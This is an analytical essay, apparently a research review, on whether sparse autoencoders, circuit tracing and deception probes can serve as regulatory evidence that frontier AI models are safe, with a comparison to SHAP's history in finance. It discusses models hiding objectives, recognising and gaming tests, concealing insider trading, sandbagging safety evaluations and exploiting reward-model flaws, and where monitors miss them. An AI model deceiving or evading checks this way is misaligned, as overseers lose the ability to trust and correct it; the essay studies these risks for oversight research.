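| Interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 | The model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive | Supporting; Anthropic released the model | Only with access to the model's internals |
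| Activation probes at OpenAI | This activity needs a closer look | Can lead to a pause in training, after further checks | Only with the probes, the activations and the incident records |
| Goodfire's analysis of OpenAI's training runs | Explanations of unwanted behaviour | Exploratory, as planned | Goodfire is an outsider, but it works on OpenAI's terms |

### What the rules require

The rules on frontier AI do not appear to name any of these methods or accept one as proof that a model is safe. The broadest comparison is *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, by Seth and Sankarapu (2026) of Lexsi Labs. They list 21 laws, codes, guidelines and other instruments, and record the level of model access that each one's accepted evidence assumes.

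They record behavioural tests and documentation for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but only behavioural tests for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. They checked Article 55 against the legal text but relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the code, so their entry for the code is weaker evidence about its exact wording.

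California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their catastrophic risk assessments in a transparency report and to report critical incidents within 15 days. As Seth and Sankarapu read the law, the state accepts the developer's own account without an outside audit before launch. A developer could include a probe's results in its report but does not have to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian and the European rules.

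Illinois's SB 315 introduces independent audits from 2028. Whether auditors can examine a model's activations as well as its outputs will affect what they can establish about its internals. At the federal level, OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls" under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. That commitment does not specify which methods the assessments should use.

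### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule relies on and the access independent verifiers can get. The gap matters most for claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model that never had one, so good results do little to tell them apart.

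Some simple arithmetic shows how little. Suppose that a model without a hidden objective always passes the tests, while a model with one passes with probability $q$. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new odds of a hidden objective}=q\times\text{old odds}$$

If $q$ is 0.2, a pass reduces an overseer's initial suspicion of 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) to about 2 per cent. If $q$ is 0.95, perhaps because the model usually recognises tests and behaves well in them, the suspicion falls only to about 9.5 per cent.

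Seth and Sankarapu's argument that behavioural tests cannot verify absence is therefore strongest when $q$ is close to 1. At lower values the tests provide evidence, but an overseer rarely has a good estimate of $q$ for a model that might be hiding something. The same formula applies to a search with probes or sparse autoencoders, where $q$ is the chance that the search misses an objective that is there. Seth and Sankarapu think claims of absence need this internal evidence, but that it is not yet mature enough to settle them.

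Their inventory contains 17 governance instruments introduced since 2019 and four others for comparison: a 2019 OECD recommendation, a United Nations resolution, developers' voluntary safety frameworks, and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. The access scale has five levels:

- Behavioural: the verifier can only query the model and observe its outputs.
- Outside-the-box: the verifier also receives documentation.
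- Grey-box: the verifier can examine some internals, such as activations.
- White-box: the verifier has the full weights, the training data and the training process.
- State-embedded: a government body has privileged access by law.

Of the 17 instruments, only the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and the UK's voluntary testing arrangements involve grey-box access, and both do so only in part. None involves white-box access, which the vetoed SB 1047 would have assumed.

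Each instrument then gets a colour: green if verifiers already have the access they need, amber if they could get it through a special arrangement with the developer, and red if they lack it and no one provides it at scale. Sixteen instruments are amber and three (SB 53, SB 1047 and the AI Act's high-risk rules) are red. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, is partly green because it mostly covers properties that an outsider can test, such as bias and robustness. The UN resolution has no colour. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that none of the instruments keeps all its claims within what verifiers can supply.

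The colours rest on Seth and Sankarapu's judgement, as they acknowledge, and don't follow consistently from the stated rule. Under that rule, an instrument that accepts behavioural evidence should be green, because verifiers already have behavioural access. Japan's guidelines for business accept only behavioural evidence but are amber. SB 53 and Article 55 have the same access code, yet SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. Seth and Sankarapu explain SB 53's colour by saying that behavioural tests and documents cannot verify claims such as the absence of hidden objectives. The colours therefore seem to reflect the access that a strong safety claim would need more than the access that the accepted evidence requires.

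It is also debatable whether the rules depend on such strong claims. SB 53 explicitly calls for a report on how a developer assessed catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a report is meaningful only if developers can establish that certain dangers are absent. They concede that legislators may have chosen to hold developers accountable for their process because no one could verify the outcome. Their overall conclusion held when they tried other colours for the five most contestable instruments, but they still assumed that the rules depend on absence claims.

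We can more safely make the narrower claim that the evidence these rules accept cannot show that a model has no hidden objective. Independent verifiers also rarely get the activations they would need to look for one. A regulator who treats a completed report as proof that a model has no hidden objective is concluding more than the evidence supports.

Seth and Sankarapu also say that the largest developers other than Anthropic have retreated from ambitious interpretability research. Their main example is Google DeepMind, which has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards more pragmatic uses of interpretability. OpenAI's probes and its agreement with Goodfire came after their paper and count somewhat against their account, though both are also pragmatic uses.

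The November assessments could also narrow the gap at OpenAI. Seth and Sankarapu count only access that verifiers routinely get, so these one-off arrangements would not change the colours they assign. The arrangements depend on OpenAI's consent, and verifiers the company has not invited have no comparable access.

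## How well have sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and probes been tested as evidence?

Access to a model's activations would close only part of the audit gap. Auditors would also need to know how often their methods miss a property that is present and how often they report one that is absent. Researchers have estimated both rates for a few probes. For sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, they have mostly tested more basic things, such as whether the method beats a simpler one and whether it produces the same result when repeated.

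### Null models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested each small volume of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 50 of them will produce one.

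*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for AI, in which researchers run their whole analysis on a null model, such as an untrained network with random weights. If the method still returns an explanation, a similar explanation of the trained network deserves much less trust.

The paper demonstrates the problem using BERT, an older language model, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because the activations probably do contain information about sentiment. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with "awful", even though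 the network hasn't learned to work out sentiment.

Evaluators therefore need to compare a probe's score with the null model's score as well as with chance. Suppose a probe is right 80 per cent of the time on a trained model and 72 per cent on a random one, when guessing would give 50. It beats chance by 30 points, but only 8 of those can come from what the model learned. In the paper's tests on probes, such comparisons eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

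Besides using random weights, researchers can build a null by randomising a single block of layers or taking a copy of the model from partway through training. For a claim about hidden objectives, a more useful null would be a fully trained model without a hidden objective. A random network can't hold a conversation, so a method could easily tell it apart from a scheming model without detecting anything about objectives. Nobody can be certain that a trained model has no hidden objective, but developers could approximate this null by training two copies of a model that differ only in an objective deliberately added to one.

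### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before it tested whether they were useful for a practical safety task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get round a model's safeguards. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a dangerous-sounding passage contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other data sets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

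An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on these unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used only one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features fitted them and handled similar prompts well, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. These probes did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. This is a serious problem for claims that something is absent from a model, because an auditor who searched only the SAE's features could miss something that a simple probe would find in the original activations.

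The SAE was useful for exploring the data, because its features showed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. A detector could have relied on these differences. The team removed them before comparing the methods, so the linear probes also benefited from the SAE. After this project and similar results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool.

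Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported one of those similar results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They tested probes in difficult conditions where they expected SAE features to help, including scarce data and wrong labels. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that probes built on SAEs did not consistently beat the baselines. SAEs initially looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

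Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what these experiments show about SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that decomposed the activations perfectly might not produce better detectors than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments test whether a detector generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one implied the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. The team member added that the team had changed its priorities because of many results, not just this one.

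Marks is right that a poor detector doesn't prove a poor decomposition. For example, "harmful intent" might not be a single concept inside the model. But the loss on reconstructed activations is harder to explain this way, because that test used an ordinary probe. An overseer who wants to detect something that researchers can label also has a fairly clear reason to choose the linear probe, which takes less compute and worked better.

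### Do sparse autoencoders beat random ones?

Many researchers judge an SAE by whether its features have sensible descriptions. According to *Dead Salmons*, Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. A sensible description therefore doesn't by itself show that a feature reflects something the model learned. A feature that is active on legal citations, for example, may be responding to patterns in the text that almost any processing would preserve.

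Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs in two other ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE to recover the features. When all features were equally common, one kind, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variation.

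Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common, as would be expected when the training loss gives little weight to rare patterns. This is a problem for anyone looking for a hidden objective that affects the model only in unusual circumstances. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real model, so the percentages don't carry over directly. But the results show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

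For the other test, Korznikov and colleagues used real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, and restricted learning in parts of the SAE. One version kept the decoder, which holds the features' directions, at its random starting values. Another did the same with the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, the normal SAE should have easily beaten all three.

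| Score | Normal SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs and the second for BatchTopK SAEs. In the editing test, researchers tried, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for Paris. A language model could also describe the features of the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE nearly as well as those of the normal one (0.88 against 0.90).

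Most of the near-ties involve the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means pointing the same way and 0 means at right angles. A direction of length 1 at this limit has a component of 0.8 along its starting point and another of

$$\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$$

at right angles to it, which training can point towards any concept it likes. The feature can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept unrelated to its starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder could also learn freely. A soft-frozen SAE can thus learn a good deal, and the completely frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

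Even the completely frozen versions sometimes did well. When researchers detected a concept such as sentiment using only the single best feature, a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the normal one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves, which seems right. A good score on these tests is therefore very weak evidence that a given SAE has found the model's own concepts.

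SAEs have done better against a different baseline. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed different combinations of the 16 most active features for each prompt, much as SHAP does with inputs. They then measured how much of the change in the model's behaviour they could predict by adding up the features' individual effects. For the baseline, they mixed the same 16 contributions into new directions with the same total.

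In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, adding up individual effects predicted the combined effect better for the original features than for the mixed directions. When Mistral 7B chose between singular and plural verbs, individual effects left about 2 per cent of the variation unexplained for the original features, against about 12 per cent for the mixed directions. This is good evidence that SAE directions are not arbitrary. An overseer who has measured the effects of several active features separately can often predict what removing them together will do. The test provides no evidence about concepts for which the SAE has no feature, or about whether the labels are right.

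### Do two sparse autoencoders find the same features?

An SAE starts training from random values, which researchers control with a number called a seed. If SAEs discover the concepts a model uses, SAEs trained with different seeds should find mostly the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that changing only the random seed can greatly change which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. They paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 30 per cent of features were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent for smaller SAEs on the much smaller Pythia 160M. When they compared nine SAEs on Pythia, an average of about 35 per cent of each SAE's features appeared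 in none of the other eight. SAEs with the older ReLU design were more consistent.

Many of the features not shared between SAEs trained with different random seeds still had good descriptions. An auditor who finds no feature related to deception in one SAE might therefore have found one in an SAE trained with a different seed. Training several SAEs would help, but Paulo and Belrose found that the number of unshared features fell only slowly as they added more SAEs.

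Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small, old language model, and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared almost always, while a smaller group almost never did.

Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words. Although the individual features changed with the seed, together they occupied roughly the same region of activation space each time, so the SAEs were apparently dividing up that region in different ways.

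This should reassure a researcher who wants to know what usually drives a model's output, but it is less reassuring for an overseer looking for rare behaviour, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance across ordinary text. A feature linked to a rare trigger would look unimportant on that measure, however much damage the behaviour could do.

More training data also makes features more consistent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with ones trained on 500 million tokens. For one kind of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data came close to that SAE at reconstruction and at detecting a concept with a single feature, and they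 sometimes did better on some measures, including how easy the features were to describe. A developer could therefore report high scores for an SAE even if most of its individual features would not be found again with more training data.

It is unclear whether more data would eventually solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge if, among other conditions, only one set of features minimises the training loss. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, argue that the usual loss gives no reason to expect this, because it rewards a sparse reconstruction of one layer and doesn't account for how the model produced the activations or will use them. They propose instead a set of numbers that describe how activations change from layer to layer, and prove that researchers can recover these numbers reliably from enough data under certain assumptions. But the numbers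 don't break the model's computation into readable concepts, and the directions associated with them were worse than a standard statistical technique at predicting the effects of disabling parts of GPT-2.

### How much do circuits explain?

Circuit tracing inherits some of these problems because it usually relies on learned features, although researchers can check its graphs by intervention.

Two figures from Anthropic indicate how much the graphs leave out. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their replacement model without the corrections that force it to match the original, its most likely next token matched the original's about half the time on a varied set of prompts. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

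A success rate of one in four can be excellent for research, because scientists can study the prompts that work. An auditor has less freedom to choose prompts. If the method fails on the prompt that raised concern, the graph won't establish what the model was doing, and the auditor can't take reassurance from seeing nothing suspicious in it.

For simpler behaviours, researchers can measure how much a circuit accounts for. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this with sentences in which Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They used two measures:

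$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is how much higher the model scores the correct verb than the incorrect one. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit alone, $\bar C$ is everything except the circuit, and $\emptyset$ is the model with all the components under study disabled. The researchers disable a component by setting it to its average value. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the whole model, 3.6 for the circuit alone, 0.2 for the rest of the model, and 0 for the disabled model. Then faithfulness is 0.9, where a perfect circuit would score 1, and completeness is 0.05, where a perfect circuit would score 0.

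Arora and colleagues came close to perfect scores using about 200 of the model's own neurons, and their circuits were as small as those built from SAE features. This contradicts the common assumption that researchers must translate neurons into learned features to find a compact circuit. Using neurons also avoids the unlabelled errors that learned features leave behind, although a reader still has to work out what each neuron does.

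Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies. When asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city, the model appears to identify the state first and then its capital. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for this intermediate step and could change the answer by altering them. The two teams found similar reasoning in different models using different units of analysis, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

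A circuit can pass a faithfulness test without being the only explanation. Suppose a model has two separate routes that detect a plural subject, and either is enough to produce "are". A circuit containing just one of these routes would be perfectly faithful. The completeness score would reveal that the circuit is incomplete, because the model still produces "are" when researchers disable that route.

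It would not settle every disagreement. For example, if a circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, one researcher might describe it as "A or B, but not both", and another as "A without B, or B without A". The two descriptions involve different intermediate steps but give the same output for every input. To decide between them, researchers would have to intervene on those steps, and even that may not be enough.

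Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in small networks that computed logical functions, where they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. *Dead Salmons* reports that such studies have found incompatible explanations even for random networks. Real language models are too large to search exhaustively, so the experiments don't show how common the problem is in those models. *Dead Salmons* argues that false discoveries become more likely as the number of possible explanations grows, and suggests more targeted interventions as a remedy.

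Because several circuits may be correct, an auditor who wants to show that an answer was innocent has to rule out every other route to that answer. This matters less for showing that a particular feature can cause a model to lie, since that requires only one route, which an intervention can demonstrate.

### How often do probes catch deception?

Probes have the best test results of the three methods, and their most important test concerns deception. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025, Apollo Research) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used simple role-play. The paper then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

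The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the data set. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses.

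These results are impressive, especially because the test situations differed from the training examples. But the 1 per cent figure comes from chat data unrelated to deception. A conversation about insider trading might set off the probe more often even when the model is honest, because the subject resembles what the probe was trained to detect. The researchers also needed situations where they knew the model was being deceptive. A model that deceives for its own reasons, in a way nobody has anticipated, might have different internal activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that their probes were promising for monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

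Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues tested lie detectors more widely in *Liars' Bench*, which covers seven data sets and four open models. They found that existing techniques, including those using a model's internals, systematically missed some kinds of lies. The failures were worst where the transcript alone did not reveal the lie, which is where overseers most need an internal method.

Linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly in DeepMind's experiment, which also supports using probes, but this task is easier than detecting deception. A person can usually tell from a prompt whether the user wants something harmful, so accurate labels are easy to get, whereas labelling a response as deceptive requires knowing what the model believed.

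### What is a clean result worth?

The calculation for a passed behavioural test also works for a clean result from a probe, once it allows for false alarms. The chance of a miss is 1 minus the probe's recall, which is the share of real cases it catches. Suppose the overseer again starts with a 10 per cent chance that a property is present. The probe catches 95 per cent of real cases and gives false alarms in 1 per cent of the others. After a clean result, the chance that the property is present is

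$$\frac{0.10\times0.05}{0.10\times0.05+0.90\times0.99}\approx0.6\%$$

The 95 per cent recall comes from a benchmark. It would be strong reassurance if it held in the case the overseer is worried about, but it may be lower there.

| Recall on the real case | Chance of the property after a clean result | Chance of the property after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
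| 20% | 8.2% | 69% |

If recall falls to 50 per cent, a clean result leaves about nine times as much risk as the benchmark suggested. An alarm loses much less of its value, because its reliability depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Developers can measure that rate on ordinary conversations, but they can't measure recall on a kind of deception they have never seen.

Even modest doubt about the benchmark makes a difference. Suppose the overseer gives a one in five chance that the probe doesn't respond at all to the relevant kind of deception, and otherwise trusts the 95 per cent. The chance of a miss is then

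$$0.8\times0.05+0.2\times1=0.24$$

and a clean result lowers the original 10 per cent only to about 2.6 per cent. Running the same probe on more responses wouldn't remove this doubt. If the probe doesn't respond to that kind of deception, it will miss the hundredth example as well as the first.

The 10 per cent starting point is also much higher than the rate of deception in most conversations. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches 95 of them but raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A probe with these error rates can still be useful as the first stage of a monitor, as at OpenAI, if something else checks the alarms.

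### The auditing game

Probes detect properties that someone has already thought to label. The best evidence that interpretability can help find something unexpected comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was.

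The hidden objective was to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first taught the model about supposed flaws in these systems, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws, and it exploited others too. A team therefore had to discover the common purpose behind the model's odd habits.

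Three of the four teams succeeded. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. Because the teams worked blind, they couldn't just look for a feature that confirmed what they already knew. This makes the game a much more realistic test of auditing than showing that a known concept has a matching feature.

The result doesn't show how much the interpretability methods contributed, because the teams had different access. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The fourth team may have failed because it lacked the weights, the data or both, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

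Marks's discussion of the DeepMind results suggests that the data mattered. He wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, had proved a good baseline in the auditing game. He took this mainly as a sign that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised. An auditor who has the data may therefore not need an SAE. The game did not include a team that had only the weights and so couldn't search the data.

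Marks still sees a role for interpretability where researchers can't get suitable labels. For example, one model might give the answers it represents as true, while another gives the answers people already believe. If the people in the training data are always right, both models give the same answers on that data, and nobody can label examples that separate them. A probe trained on those answers could learn either pattern, but someone who can read a model's features might be able to tell which pattern the model follows.

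The evidence for this idea is mixed so far. Marks and others used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions, without needing examples labelled by gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words also did well. Marks agreed that the task had been easier than expected and said he was now less confident that the technique would work on harder ones, but he did not think this refuted the argument. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise much in practice if people put enough effort into creating suitable data.

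Another limitation of the auditing game is that all four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, so the results can't show how often a capable team would report one in a model that had none. They also can't show how strongly a team's failure to find a hidden objective suggests that there isn't one. To estimate either, researchers would have to give teams some models with hidden objectives and some without, then count both the false reports and the missed objectives.

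## Does the SHAP precedent carry over to frontier AI?

The argument from SHAP's history to frontier AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms relied on SHAP for particular purposes before anyone had adequately tested it for them.
2. They did so because rules demanded explanations, reviewers couldn't check them, and changing methods was costly.
3. Overseers of frontier AI face the same three conditions.
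4. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and probes therefore risk becoming accepted evidence of safety before anyone has shown that they can support it.

None of the works discussed here makes the whole argument. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise feature attribution and SAEs together, as methods that researchers developed before settling what an explanation was for. They exempt research aimed mainly at scientific understanding, so their criticism applies to SAEs only when someone offers the results as useful to a stakeholder such as an overseer. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) lists SAEs among techniques that raised hopes and then disappointed, along with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most.

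Both comparisons are about research, not about what regulators accept. Seth and Sankarapu do point out that a saliency map could technically satisfy the AI Act's requirement that overseers interpret outputs correctly, but their main concern is behavioural tests. It is our own inference that the three conditions led firms to rely on SHAP too early and could lead them to rely on the newer methods too early as well.

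### Did the three conditions cause the early reliance?

By 2020 data scientists were using SHAP's output to decide whether models were ready, and the general proof that it can't reliably predict the effect of a change came in 2022. That order is fairly well established. It is less certain that SHAP was used in compliance files before the proof, because nobody has published a sample of those files.

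The lender's SHAP values decomposed the model's output with no remainder, but a reader could wrongly conclude from them that clearing the arrears would not help. Some people still treat SHAP's mathematics as a qualification for regulatory use. *SHARC* (2026), a paper on the models banks use to calculate how much capital they need, calls SHAP particularly well suited to regulation. It argues that SHAP's axioms closely match what model governance requires, including completeness and a decomposition with no remainder.

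The causal claim is weaker. All three conditions also applied to LIME, which came out a year before SHAP, yet SHAP became more common in UK finance. The conditions may explain why firms adopted an under-tested method, but not why they chose SHAP. Free software and fast, exact results for decision trees probably mattered more to that choice. So even if the argument is right, it does little to help overseers predict which newer methods will become entrenched.

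SHAP is also a single case, chosen here because of how it turned out. Someone else could pick precedents that ended well. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites MIAME, a set of minimum reporting rules for experiments that measure gene activity, and GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, as signs that interpretability researchers could agree on standards too. Neither these examples nor SHAP can show how often a young method becomes accepted evidence too early. Measuring that would require a list of methods chosen without regard to their outcomes.

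### Are the same conditions present?

There is demand for explanations of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes uses, including decisions that the law requires to be explainable. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) observes that regulations increasingly include interpretability requirements, citing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and EU data protection law's limits on automated decisions. Both cover the kind of decision for which firms already use SHAP. But the rules on frontier models mostly accept behavioural tests and documents, so a developer can comply without any interpretability results.

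For now, the argument may therefore fit behavioural tests better than it fits SAEs. Seth and Sankarapu describe three pressures that favour quick, simple evidence: the rush to deploy, competition between countries, and the convenience of easy-to-run measures. They expect that once one rule allows such evidence, later rules will copy it. They present this as a reasonable starting assumption, not a proven mechanism.

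Interpretability results for frontier AI most resemble SHAP's in that reviewers can't easily check them. According to Lan and colleagues, interpretability has no widely enforced standards for auditing its experiments. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about how neural networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. As Barez and colleagues describe the dispute, the first study explained the networks' method using representation theory, which turns the elements of a group into matrices, while the second used cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. A third study then found both accounts incomplete and fitted them into a broader one. Peer reviewers accepted two incompatible explanations of this narrow task, so a regulator could easily accept a wrong explanation of a frontier model.

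Lan and colleagues also report that people in safety-critical fields make little use of mechanistic findings because they can't certify that the findings are valid, which counts against the argument. Banks adopted SHAP despite similar doubts. One possible reason is that banks had to give some explanation for their decisions, while a hospital that distrusts a circuit diagram can ignore it. If so, being unable to check results is dangerous mainly when a rule requires someone to produce them.

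There is least evidence that switching methods is difficult. Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority without having to rewrite customer letters or get permission from a supervisory authority. Developers generally have to train new probes for each new model anyway, so they have regular chances to change methods. Switching could become harder, though. Anthropic already rates the risk of new models by comparing them with older ones. If those ratings came to depend on interpretability scores, it could no longer compare new ratings with earlier ones after changing the method.

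### Reasons to expect a better outcome

Researchers can test claims about a model's internals by intervening on those internals. Under the definition in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mechanistic explanations must be causal and falsifiable. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that earlier explainable AI research took a divide-and-conquer approach and so failed to show how systems work as a whole, which safety requires. On this view, SHAP's record is a poor guide to methods that try to explain a model's mechanisms.

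The difference is smaller than it looks, because SHAP's users could always run a much easier test, changing one input and running the model again, and people still drew conclusions from charts without trying it. Being able to test an explanation protects overseers only if someone runs the test. An intervention also needs a target, so researchers can't use it to test a feature they haven't found.

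The newer methods have also faced serious criticism sooner than SHAP did. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers could extract SAE features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. In March 2025, less than a year later, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving SAEs a lower priority. SHAP had been available for over two years before the first major criticism appeared. The comparison is loose, because researchers had been applying SAEs to smaller models since 2023.

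The same team then changed its approach more broadly. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a move from reverse-engineering whole models to work that researchers can test on tasks linked to a concrete safety goal. It draws on Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise evaluations, where adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

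Researchers changed course on SAEs before any rule depended on them, which is the best reason to expect a different outcome. But published criticism helps only if policymakers hear about it. Insurance supervisors still named SHAP in 2025, years after the main negative results. Sharkey and colleagues warn that companies publish interpretability research selectively. They also cite a false claim by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the black-box problem had been resolved. Policymakers who rely on company announcements and investors may therefore get a much more optimistic view than researchers do.

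Finally, most people who use the newer methods are specialists. An engineer who gets a strange result from a probe can look at the transcript or repeat the experiment, while a refused loan applicant can do neither. But the people who misread SHAP's output in the 2020 study were data scientists, so expertise did not fully protect its users. Specialists also have to explain their results to others, which 15 of the 34 respondents in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey had found difficult to do for end users. A board member or regulator who reads a result in a system card may know no more about SAEs than a loan officer knows about Shapley values.

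### Reasons to expect a worse one

A few developers hold the weights of the most capable models. Seth and Sankarapu note that the deception probes and the auditing game both relied on access that independent verifiers do not have under current rules. The developer also chooses which layers, prompts and features to report. A lender has similar freedom when it picks a comparison group for SHAP, but an examiner who can query the lender's model is much more likely to notice.

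Wider access would not be enough by itself. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* concludes that the problem of using interpretability to support credible claims that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is "largely unsolved", even for models with public weights.

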